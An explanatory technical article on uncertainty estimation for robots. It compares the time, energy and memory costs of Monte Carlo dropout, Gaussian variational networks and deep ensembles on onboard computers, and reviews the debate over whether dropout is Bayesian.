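# The computational cost of Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks on robots' onboard hardware

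## What uncertainty estimates are for and what an onboard computer can afford

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the distance to everything in view. The output has the same form whether or not the network's training gave it any basis for that output. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) and Bayesian neural networks are two ways of estimating how uncertain the output is. Both run the network several times on the same input, with random changes to its units or weights each time, and a wide spread among the outputs indicates high uncertainty. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass, and T is the number of sampled passes per input. These estimates are clearly useful to robots, but robots have small computers, small batteries and little time for repeated passes.

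A toy-sized car that navigates with a single camera can use a depth network to estimate the distance of every pixel, so it doesn't need a laser scanner, which would be heavy and use a lot of power. But *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) reports that Depth Anything V2, a depth network trained to work across many kinds of scene, drops to zero accuracy on some images of ordinary indoor rooms. The car has no true distances to check against while driving, so it cannot measure the error directly. If a reliable warning came with the bad depth map, the car could slow down, stop, look again from another angle, or switch on a second sensor that it normally leaves off to save power. To serve as that warning, an uncertainty estimate has to be high on the images where the depth is wrong, and it has to arrive before the car reaches an obstacle.

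### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that more data of the same kind would not reduce. Kendall and Gal (2017) helped popularise this distinction in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained a depth network on a quarter, a half and all of an outdoor dataset. The epistemic part of the variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric part stayed near 0.5. When they gave the fully trained network indoor images, the epistemic part rose to 4.87 but the aleatoric part did not rise.

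When a classifier produces several sampled predictions, their uncertainty is usually calculated with entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the samples' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder, called mutual information. Suppose two samples both give 50% "obstacle" and 50% "free". The total is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and all of it is aleatoric because the two distributions are identical. If one sample instead gives 100% "obstacle" and the other 100% "free", the average and the total are the same as before, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Measuring the epistemic part requires comparing distributions, and a single ordinary pass produces only one, which is the main reason to run more passes.

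The division is harder to apply outside textbook cases. Suppose the designers trained the depth network only in clear weather and the robot drives into fog. The uncertainty looks epistemic because the training data contained no fog, yet another million clear-weather images need not reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the model must predict a label in a second region, where a hidden bit fixes it. The epistemic measure stays at its full value however large the training set grows, but one observation from the second region removes it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from the kind that only a different source of data removes. Even if one training image in ten thousand showed fog, a training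 set much smaller than ten thousand images would teach the network almost nothing about it. Fog also adds aleatoric uncertainty, because it scatters light from distant objects before the light reaches the lens, and more foggy training data cannot recover that light.

A pixel on the edge of a chair collects light from both the chair and the wall behind it, so two depths are defensible. Kendall and Gal found high aleatoric uncertainty along such boundaries and for distant objects. More photographs from the same camera will not reduce this uncertainty, but a better camera would, and their conference poster describes aleatoric uncertainty as something that greater sensor precision can explain away. A larger network might also help. In one experiment in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), networks with only one or two hidden units stayed too uncertain even with 20,000 training examples, but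 the excess disappeared in wider networks. Judged only by the effect of more data, that excess would have looked like noise. Designers shrink networks to fit onboard chips, so some of the apparent noise at object edges in a small robot's depth estimates may come from the network's reduced size.

The paper proposes asking whether more data, more computation or a bigger model would reduce a given uncertainty. It also reports that Sale and colleagues defend the old division, arguing that the two labels make sense relative to a stated setup. That seems the useful reading for a robot, because its training data and network are fixed once it leaves the workshop, and the main thing it can still change is its position. Driving closer may resolve a blurred edge, but it helps much less when the robot is in fog and its training set contained none.

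Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean more things than two terms can cover. They single out as misleading Kendall and Gal's claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal's own results partly support this criticism. The claim held in their depth experiment, but when they trained a network to label road scenes and tested it on indoor ones, its average aleatoric score rose from 0.111 to 0.264.

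### Calibration, ECE and NLL

A classifier's last step, the softmax, rescales its raw scores to sum to one, which makes them look like probabilities. Klein (2025) points out in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that these scores are uncalibrated, and that networks often give wrong answers high scores when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning far outside the training data. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

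Suppose a network judges for 20 images whether the path ahead is clear or blocked. On ten images it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and is right seven times. On the other ten it gives 0.6 and is right six times. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the images:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.9 − 0.7| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

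Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over all images, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A right answer given with probability 0.9 scores 0.11 and a wrong one scores 2.30, and the average over the 20 images is 0.72. If the network had given its answers on the first ten images a probability of 0.7, its ECE would be zero and its NLL 0.64. Confident errors dominate the score because a single wrong answer given with probability 0.999 scores 6.9.

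A depth network outputs a distance, so its NLL takes a slightly different form. If the network predicts a mean and a variance v for a pixel, the NLL is (error)² / (2v) + ½ ln(2πv). An error of one metre gives an NLL of 1.4 when the predicted standard deviation is one metre, and 48.6 when it is ten centimetres. For ECE, Sudhakar and colleagues define confidence as the probability that the predicted distribution assigns to depths within 25% of the predicted depth. They compare this with how often the true depth falls in that range.

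Both scores can mislead. If a network gave a confidence of 0.65, the overall share of right answers, to all 20 images above, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence could not distinguish risky images from safe ones. Its NLL would be only slightly worse, at 0.65 compared with 0.64. NLL also depends on accuracy, so better depth predictions lower it even when the uncertainty estimate has not improved. Sudhakar and colleagues add that calibration scores are uninformative where a network is wrong nearly everywhere, which is when a robot most needs the warning.

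Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing its raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compared several classifiers on two medical datasets. On one, a network trained to output evidence for each class had the best raw ECE, but fitting a separate temperature for each model reversed the average ordering. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation at run time, so a fair comparison with MC dropout should first apply it to the plain network.

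### Three jobs for one number

People want three things from an uncertainty estimate and tend to use the word "reliable" for all of them. A planner that weighs a 5% chance of collision against a detour needs calibration, meaning that the probabilities are correct. A robot that can send only the worst tenth of its images to a slower sensor needs them ranked correctly by how likely they are to be wrong, and the exact values hardly matter. A delivery robot that has left the building it was trained for needs a warning that its images no longer resemble the training data.

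An uncertainty estimate can do one of these jobs well and another badly. The network that gave 0.65 to everything was perfectly calibrated but could not rank its predictions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' ECE had little or no correlation with their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison for image networks. They ran many methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To test how well each method ranked images by uncertainty, they used its scores to reject a growing share of the images and measured accuracy on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. To test whether the methods could detect unfamiliar inputs, they added photographs of textures, plants and animals from other collections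 and checked whether these received higher uncertainty scores. Deep ensembles, which are several separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty, clearly beat the single network on this second test. The extra computation may therefore help little if a robot only has to rank its images, and much more if it may enter unfamiliar surroundings, though these tests used ensembles on photographs, not MC dropout on a robot.

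Researchers have not settled which uncertainty measure to compute from the samples either. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information, an epistemic measure, worked best for spotting unfamiliar inputs, while the best measure for ranking was the one that matched the user's loss. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites three studies in which aleatoric measures did better than epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Those results would not show that one pass is enough, because the aleatoric measure in such a decomposition is itself an average over samples or ensemble members.

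### Time, energy and memory

Latency is the time from receiving an input to having the result. Throughput is the number of results per second. A processor that handles ten images at once can have high throughput even if each image takes a long time. Latency is the measure that matters for avoiding a collision. At two metres per second, a car with a latency of 140 milliseconds travels 28 centimetres before it has the depth map for the image it just took. With a latency of 36 milliseconds, it travels about 7 centimetres.

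Those latencies come from the 130-gram car described in *Enabling DNN Uncertainty Onboard a Test Platform for Resource-Constrained Robots*. Wiley, Sudhakar and colleagues built it around a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. With a small depth network, FastDepth, running on the main processor, the car processed 7 images per second and used 60% of the processor, which left too little capacity for estimating uncertainty. Moving the network to a Sony IMX500, a camera with its own small accelerator, raised the rate to 28 images per second.

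Energy per image, in joules, is power multiplied by time, and it determines how many images the computer can process on one battery charge. Wiley and colleagues report 0.5 joules per prediction on the processor and 0.1 on the camera. Multiplying their average power readings by the latencies gives about 0.9 and 0.2, so the lower figures presumably exclude the power the board draws when idle. Published energy figures often differ in this way, and comparing them means little unless they include the same things.

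Memory must hold the network's weights and its intermediate results. MC dropout reuses one set of weights for every pass, whereas an ensemble of ten needs ten sets. FastDepth takes 16 megabytes in its original form, but the camera's limit is 8. Wiley and colleagues stored its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and reduced its size to 4 megabytes, so two copies would use the whole limit.

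The computers that robots carry fall into four broad classes, and the gaps between them are enormous.

| Class | Example | Power | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded GPU module | Jetson TX2 on a 4 kg racing car; Jetson Nano on a 1.8 kg teaching robot | 30 W; 15 W | 8 GB; 4 GB |
| Mobile processor | Raspberry Pi 5 on the 130 g car | about 6 W | up to 16 GB |
| FPGA | varies with the design | a few watts to a few tens | usually a few megabytes on the chip, often with more beside it |
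| Microcontroller | ATmega328 on a 16 g swarm robot | 0.1 W | 2 KB of working memory, 32 KB for the program |

An embedded GPU module is a small graphics processor that does many multiplications at once, which suits neural networks. A mobile processor is the general-purpose kind found in phones, and it has to share its time among the network, navigation and motor control. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure for one task. It can be very efficient at that task but takes much longer to program. A microcontroller is a complete tiny computer for simple control loops. Larger microcontrollers can run small networks, but even the compressed FastDepth is more than a hundred times larger than the program memory of the microcontroller in the table.

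"Embedded" in a paper's title can mean any of these. Sudhakar and colleagues measured energy use on a Jetson AGX Orin, a newer GPU module, in its 30-watt mode, which is more than four times the power the whole 130-gram car draws. A method that runs well on the Orin may be unusable on the car.

### The argument against sampling

The case that sampling is too expensive for onboard use has six premises.

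1. Sampling multiplies computation: T passes cost about T times as much as one.
2. The robot has no room for the extra computation within its limits on time, energy and memory.
3. Good estimates need many samples.
4. The samples cannot share work, so each one needs a full pass.
5. No cheaper calculation does as well.
6. Engineers cannot build hardware that makes sampling cheap.

Kendall and Gal reported that running 50 passes often made their network 50 times slower. A single pass took 150 milliseconds on their desktop graphics card. On the 130-gram car, one pass per image at 28 images per second keeps the camera's accelerator constantly busy, so a second pass would halve the frame rate. Ten passes per image at 28 images per second would take 28 watts by Wiley and colleagues' energy figure, four times the car's total power.

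A designer in that position could still take only a few samples, share most of the computation among them, replace them with a less demanding calculation, or change the chip. Premises 3 to 6 are meant to rule these out, and the argument fails for any robot that can use even one of them. Klein built working examples of some of these options. One calculates the spread by formula in a single pass, another uses several small final layers that share one large network, and a third draws its randomness from fluctuations of light in an optical chip.

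Whether such substitutes are good enough depends on the job. A method might rank a robot's errors as well as 50 samples do and still fail to detect the fog, so premises 3 and 5 can be false for one robot and true for another, even if both have the same computer.

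## How Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks work, and why each prediction costs more

An ordinary network predicts with the one set of weights it had when training stopped. Many other sets would have fitted the training data about as well, and they may give different answers for a new image. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible sets, giving each set w a share proportional to its posterior probability p(w | D), where D is the training data:

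p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The averaged prediction is narrow when the plausible weights give similar predictions for the input x, and wide when those predictions differ. The variation among them is the epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where the prior p(w) is a distribution over weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data. The numerator is easy to calculate for any one w, but p(D) is itself an integral over every possible w. FastDepth, the depth network on the 130-gram car, has about four million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of four million sets of weights to try, each needing a run through the whole training set. The integral can't be solved algebraically either, because, as Blundell,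 Cornebise and colleagues (2015) note in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, the form of a neural network is not suited to exact integration.

Practical methods therefore make two substitutions. They replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) that a computer can draw from, and they replace the integral with an average over T draws:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y | x, w_t), with each w_t drawn from q

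Each draw is a different set of weights and needs its own forward pass, so T draws take T times the computation of one. Averaging a finite number of draws causes sampling error, which shrinks as T grows. Running more passes doesn't reduce the approximation error that comes from using q.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from something very close to the true posterior, would avoid most of the approximation error. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, describe it as too slow for deep networks. Variational inference is the usual alternative. It picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior, measuring closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over draws from q, of log q(w) − log p(w | D), and it is zero only when the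 two distributions match. The unknown p(D) appears in it as a constant that does not depend on q, so the search can ignore it and minimise what remains:

F(q) = KL(q ‖ prior) − average over q of log p(D | w)

The first part grows as q moves away from the prior, and the second is smaller when the drawn weights fit the data. Gradient descent can minimise F much as it minimises an ordinary training loss. MC dropout and Gaussian variational networks both start from F but use different forms of q.

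### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. It switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them, and normally all units are switched back on for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this training already fits a distribution q over the weights.

A layer's learned weights form a matrix M. For each input to the layer, dropout draws a value that is 0 with probability r (the dropout rate) and 1 otherwise. Setting an input to zero has the same effect as setting its column of weights to zero, so each set of draws z produces a random weight matrix W = M · diag(z). The distribution of these matrices is q, and training adjusts it by adjusting M.

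The data part of F is a sum over the N training examples, each averaged over q. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average from a single draw, in other words from one pass with one random mask, which is what dropout training does anyway. The KL part comes out approximately as a multiple of the squared weights. Engineers routinely add that quantity to the loss to keep weights small, under the name of weight decay. After scaling, the objective is the familiar one:

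loss = (1/N) Σ (error on each example under its own random mask) + λ Σ (squared weights)

On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay already has a fitted q and does not need to retrain. To use it, the robot leaves dropout on, runs T passes with fresh masks and computes two quantities from the outputs y_1 to y_T:

mean = (1/T) Σ y_t

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ y_t² − mean²

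Here 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. The training settings determine it through τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ), where a larger l makes the prior hold the weights closer to zero. Because 1/τ is the same for every image, only the spread among the passes can indicate whether an image is familiar.

Suppose the last layer computes a pixel's depth by adding contributions of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 metres from four units, for a total of 2 metres. With a dropout rate of 0.2, the software divides the remaining sum by 0.8 so that the average stays at 2 metres. A pass that drops only the 0.6-metre unit gives 1.75 metres. If five passes give 2.5, 1.75, 2.0, 2.5 and 1.5 metres, their mean is 2.05 metres and their variance, leaving out the 1/τ term, is 0.16 square metres.

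For a layer this simple, the exact variance is the sum of the squared contributions times r/(1 − r). That gives 0.30 here, and the variance across the five passes was little more than half of that. No exact formula of this kind exists for a deep network, because the outputs of one random layer go through a nonlinear function into the next. The spread in the simple layer depends on the size of the contributions, so doubling every contribution would double the standard deviation, whether or not the training data contained anything like the image.

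The same scheme works with other ways of switching off parts of a network. Müller and colleagues drop whole blocks of layers in networks where a shortcut connection carries the signal past each block. In principle a dropped block could be skipped, but their published procedure computes its output and then multiplies it by zero, so dropping it saves no computation. Ordinary dropout code does the same with single units.

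### Gaussian weights

Blundell and colleagues choose a different q in the method they call Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has its own Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, independent of all the other weights. To draw a weight, the computer takes a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and calculates

w = μ + σε

Each training step draws an ε for every weight, forms the weights, runs the network and calculates the gradient of F with respect to each w, which includes the gradient that ordinary training calculates. Because w depends smoothly on μ and σ, scaling and shifting that gradient gives the updates for both. To keep σ positive, the program stores a number ρ and uses σ = log(1 + e^ρ). For the prior, Blundell and colleagues mix a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, so that many weights stay close to zero while a few can grow large. The introductory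 text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 and 0.1 as default widths.

A Gaussian network can learn a separate uncertainty for each weight, narrower where the data determine the weight more closely. Standard MC dropout has one dropout rate per layer, which the designer sets by hand. The Gaussian network is more flexible, but it has to store two numbers for every weight instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani cited this doubling, along with slower training, as a reason to prefer dropout.

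### Counting the cost of one layer

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) gives the example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The layer has a million weights, and an ordinary pass takes a million multiplications. Drawing every weight from its Gaussian adds a million random numbers and another million multiplications, because the computer must form each weight before using it.

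Their trick is to skip the weights and draw the layer's outputs directly. Each output is a sum of inputs a_i times independent Gaussian weights, and such a sum is itself Gaussian, with

mean = Σ a_i μ_i and variance = Σ a_i² σ_i²

The computer calculates these two sums for each output, then draws only one random number per output, a thousand instead of a million. It still does two full matrix products, one for the means and one for the variances.

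| Method | Stored numbers | Random numbers per sample | Multiplications per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 1 million | none | 1 million |
| MC dropout | 1 million | 1,000 on-or-off draws | 1 million |
| Gaussian weights, each drawn separately | 2 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Gaussian weights, outputs drawn directly | 2 million | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Deep ensemble of T networks | T million | none | 1 million |

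The first premise of the case against sampling is that T passes take about T times as much computation as one. That estimate is therefore right for MC dropout but too low for Gaussian networks. Ten samples take about 10 million multiplications with MC dropout and about 20 million with Gaussian weights, however the computer draws the samples.

Kingma and colleagues designed the trick for training, where each example in a batch should have its own random weights. A robot taking T samples of one image likewise needs different random weights for each sample. If it draws the weights themselves, it must compute T separate products with T different matrices, and it cannot use the optimised routines that process a whole batch at once. Drawing the outputs instead lets it use those routines, because all T samples share the same stored means and variances.

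The saving in random numbers depends on the kind of layer. Depth networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which apply a small set of weights at every position in the image. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 32 channels in and out has 9,216 weights, but on a grid of 112 × 112 positions it has 401,408 outputs. Drawing the outputs takes over forty times as many random numbers as drawing the weights. It also treats neighbouring outputs as independent even though they share weights, so it is no longer exactly equivalent to drawing the weights.

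Generating random numbers takes time and energy, and some chips have dedicated circuits for it. Drawing all of FastDepth's weights ten times per image, at the car's 28 images per second, would require about 1.1 billion Gaussian random numbers per second. Storing a second 8-bit number for every weight would also fill the camera's memory, just as a second copy of FastDepth would.

Deep ensembles need no random numbers at prediction time, because their networks already differ after starting training with different random weights. As Müller and colleagues point out, an ensemble multiplies the computation for both training and prediction by the number of networks. Because each network also needs its own stored weights, the designer fixes the largest possible T before the robot is deployed. With MC dropout, a robot could run three passes while moving fast and thirty after it stops.

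MC dropout can take no longer than standard dropout if its passes run concurrently, as Gal and Ghahramani wrote, but this requires idle processor capacity. The car's accelerator has none at 28 images per second, and the extra multiplications still use energy when the passes run concurrently.

### How precision depends on T

If single passes have a standard deviation s, the average of T passes has a standard error of s/√T, so halving the standard error takes four times as many passes. In the four-unit example, s is 0.55 metres, so the standard error is 17 centimetres with ten passes and 8 centimetres with fifty.

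The variance is harder to estimate, and the variance is what the robot wants as a warning. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean T − 1 and variance 2(T − 1), so the relative error of the estimated variance is

√(2(T − 1)) / (T − 1) = √(2/(T − 1))

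This holds for any network and any true variance. The last column of the next table gives the chance that the image with the lower true variance receives the higher estimate, when two images' true variances differ by a factor of two and each image has its own random masks.

| T | Relative error of the variance | Chance of ranking the two images wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 39% |
| 5 | 71% | 26% |
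| 10 | 47% | 16% |
| 50 | 20% | 1% |

Reducing the relative error of the variance estimate to 10% takes 201 passes. With ten or more passes, the relative error of the standard deviation is roughly half that of the variance.

Gal and Ghahramani's formula divides by the number of passes, T, which makes the sampled part of the variance too low by a fraction 1/T on average. That is 10% at ten passes and 50% at two, and dividing by T − 1 instead corrects it. The relative error of the variance estimate can also be larger if the outputs are far from Gaussian, for example because a few rare masks change them drastically. The error is then √(2/(T − 1) + κ/T), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. With κ = 3, the error at ten passes rises from 47% to 72%.

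These figures give some support to the third premise, that good estimates need many samples. But they apply to the spread on a single output. A robot needs far fewer passes to separate images whose variances differ by a factor of twenty than images whose variances differ by a factor of two.

### The dispute over whether dropout is Bayesian

More passes bring the estimate closer to the variance under q. People have disagreed since at least 2016 about how closely the q produced by dropout resembles a posterior.

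Ian Osband objected that a posterior should narrow as data accumulate and that the dropout distribution does not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state this as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copying every training example a hundred times leaves the average loss for any given weights unchanged, so training finds the same weights, and the same dropout rate then gives the same spread. A true posterior would become much narrower, because the copies would count as new evidence. The three authors call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the weight decay stays fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it should shrink as the number of training examples grows. But in either case the dropout rate stays where the designer set it, so part of the spread reflects that choice rather than the evidence.

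Defenders of dropout respond by learning the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy", because the network can then become more certain only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs for fitting the data. Their method treats the rate as part of q. The KL term contains the entropy of the on-or-off switches, which pushes the rate towards 0.5, but this effect weakens as N grows, and the data then push the rate lower. Because an on-or-off switch has no useful gradient, the method replaces it during training with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the rate.

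They tested this on noisy points from a straight line. As the training set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell with them. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the optimal dropout rate reaches zero with unlimited data, so the approximate posterior q shrinks to a single point, as a posterior should.

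Learning the dropout rate answers the objection in principle but only partly in practice. Ten thousand points determine a straight line almost perfectly, yet the network trained on them still dropped at least a fifth of its units. *Deep Insights* also reports a deep network for which a rate of 0.5 scored better on the variational objective than no dropout but gave worse predictions on test data. With far more data, this conflict disappeared. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that this doesn't guarantee how fast the error shrinks.

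In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) criticize the form of q itself. A Gaussian spreads probability over a continuous range of weights, whereas dropout can only keep a learned weight or set it to zero. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known true model. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of the learned weights, none of which matched the true weights, so q assigned the true weights zero probability and its KL divergence from the posterior was infinite. The separate peaks in q are a by-product of dropout's on-off switches, since they appear even when the true posterior has a single peak. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that MC dropout is essentially non-Bayesian.

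The infinite divergence also undermines the original derivation, which was meant to minimise a KL divergence. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the divergence is undefined when q consists of isolated points and the posterior is continuous. Two of them had worked on the method themselves, Ghahramani as a co-author of the original paper and Hron on learning the dropout rate. They proposed replacing the points with very narrow Gaussians, or the continuous weights with a fine grid, and taking the limit. Both approaches give the same well-defined objective, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. *Deep Insights* reaches a similar result with a prior that covers only the numbers a computer can represent, and the gradients used in training do not change.

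The zero-probability argument proves less than it seems to, at least for a robot, because the robot uses the spread of the outputs and not the distribution over weights directly. A crude distribution over weights could in principle still produce a good spread. A deep ensemble also consists of a few isolated sets of weights and would give the true set a probability of zero, yet ensembles often produce useful warnings.

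### Where the spread stays too small

A network trained only on bright rooms and dark rooms should be more uncertain in a half-lit one. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) proves that MC dropout cannot produce this rise in uncertainty when the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, and dropout is not applied to the network's inputs. The variance of the output is a sum of terms, each a positive constant times the square of one unit's value. That square is a convex function of the input, meaning that between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance between two familiar regions cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends. Networks with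 independent Gaussian weights have a similar but looser limit along certain lines through the input space.

The limit comes from the approximation. Foong and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to two clusters of points with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method for sampling from the true posterior, and the uncertainty rose clearly in the gap between the clusters. With MC dropout and Gaussian variational inference, the uncertainty was as low in the gap as at the data.

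In theory, the limit disappears with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that some setting of the weights can then match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired, again provided that dropout is not applied to the inputs. But training may not find that setting, and in their experiments deeper networks often remained overconfident in the gap.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same failure with two hidden layers. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve and left out the middle of the range. Uncertainty increased in the gap and beyond the ends of the data for a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they sampled with a Markov chain method, and for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that defines a distribution over functions directly. The spread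 of MC dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant everywhere. In a second test, they used two-dimensional inputs and left a hole in the training data. MC dropout's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration looked more favourable. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and asked for predictions far beyond the last one. Both standard dropout and MC dropout gave absurd values, but MC dropout also gave a wide spread, while standard dropout was confident. Their ReLU network was much larger, with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, and it was extrapolating instead of filling a gap. The values of ReLU units tend to grow with distance from the data, and larger values mean more spread under dropout, as in the four-unit example. This growth may explain much of the wide spread, but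 it would not help with a half-lit room.

Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects MC dropout altogether, and their networks had only 32 units per layer in the tests on curves. The uncertainty did rise in the gap when they trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled the predictions. Adding passes to a single network would not have done this. Pooling requires the storage of a deep ensemble as well as the repeated passes of MC dropout.

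## What repeated passes cost on real devices

Sudhakar and colleagues measured the time and energy that sampling adds on the Jetson AGX Orin GPU module in its 30-watt mode. Their larger depth network, built on the 50-layer image network ResNet-50, takes 27 milliseconds per image. An ensemble of ten such networks adds 252 milliseconds and 1,857 millijoules, which cuts the rate from 37 images per second to 3.6. MC dropout with ten passes adds 1,854 millijoules. They don't report its latency, but if it drew the same 7.4 watts as the ensemble, it would add about 250 milliseconds.

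The networks were trained on one collection of indoor images and tested on 100 video sequences from another. Each network has an extra output that predicts the aleatoric variance of every pixel, and the single network in the table relies on that output alone. BatchEnsemble is an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The energy and memory figures show how much of each the uncertainty estimate requires beyond the depth prediction.

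| Method | Energy per image | Memory | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 4.10 | 0.24 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 3.87 | 0.24 |
| BatchEnsemble, 10 members | 1,580 mJ | 2 MB | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 networks | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The deep ensemble gave far better uncertainty estimates than MC dropout for the same energy, but it needed 1.2 gigabytes of extra memory. Its depth predictions were only slightly more accurate, with 70% of pixels within 25% of the true depth compared with 68% for the other methods, so most of the gap in NLL comes from the uncertainty estimates. MC dropout seems hard to justify here because it added 185 times as much energy as the single network's variance output did. It lowered the NLL by only 0.23, which is within the margin of error of either score (about 0.5), and left the ECE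 unchanged.

MC dropout might do better in other setups. Sudhakar and colleagues applied dropout only in the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into a depth map, so the spread of the predictions could not reflect uncertainty about the features themselves. The features were also identical in all ten passes, so a robot could compute them just once. The measured version apparently recomputed them each time, because its energy use matches that of ten full passes.

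A smaller network takes less time and energy per pass, but the uncertainty estimate still takes the same share of the total. FastDepth took 12 milliseconds on the Orin, and an ensemble of ten added 112 milliseconds and 608 millijoules. For both networks, the uncertainty estimate accounted for about 90% of the total time and energy.

At 10 metres per second, a robot travels 0.27 metres during one pass of the larger network and 2.8 metres during that pass plus the ensemble. If the computer starts on a new image only after finishing the last one, the delay can be twice as long, because an obstacle that comes into view just after the camera takes a picture won't appear until the next one. The robot then travels up to 5.6 metres before the ensemble's result includes the obstacle, compared with 0.54 metres for a single network. If the robot may travel at most half a metre while the computer processes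 one image, the ensemble limits it to 1.8 metres per second and the single network to 18.

The robot can steer by the first network's depth map before all ten networks have finished, then use the disagreement among them as a later correction. It would travel about 2.5 metres between receiving a bad depth map and being warned about it, which may be acceptable in an open field but not in a corridor.

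### Older modules and microcontrollers

Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, timed MC dropout and ensembles on the Jetson TX2 and the Jetson Nano. Their networks had only five layers and recognised spoken words, or a person's activity from motion sensors. Their own method, which calculates the spread by formula in one pass, took 9 to 19 milliseconds, at most 20% longer than the plain network. MC dropout took 20 to 28 times as long as their method, and ensembles took 2 to 8 times as long. They ran up to 30 passes of MC dropout and ensembles of three to ten networks, so these ratios are close to what we would expect if time grew linearly with the number of passes or networks.

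The networks needed many passes because fewer gave much worse estimates. On one of the activity datasets, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 30.1 with three passes, 5.6 with ten and 4.1 with thirty. At 9 milliseconds per pass, even 20 passes, the lower end of the range, take 180 milliseconds for a very small network.

Memory also ran short sooner than the size of these networks would suggest. With ensembles of about five networks, the 4-gigabyte Nano began swapping data between memory and much slower storage. Qendro and colleagues excluded the time for loading networks from their measurements, so an ensemble that doesn't fit in memory would be slower than their figures indicate.

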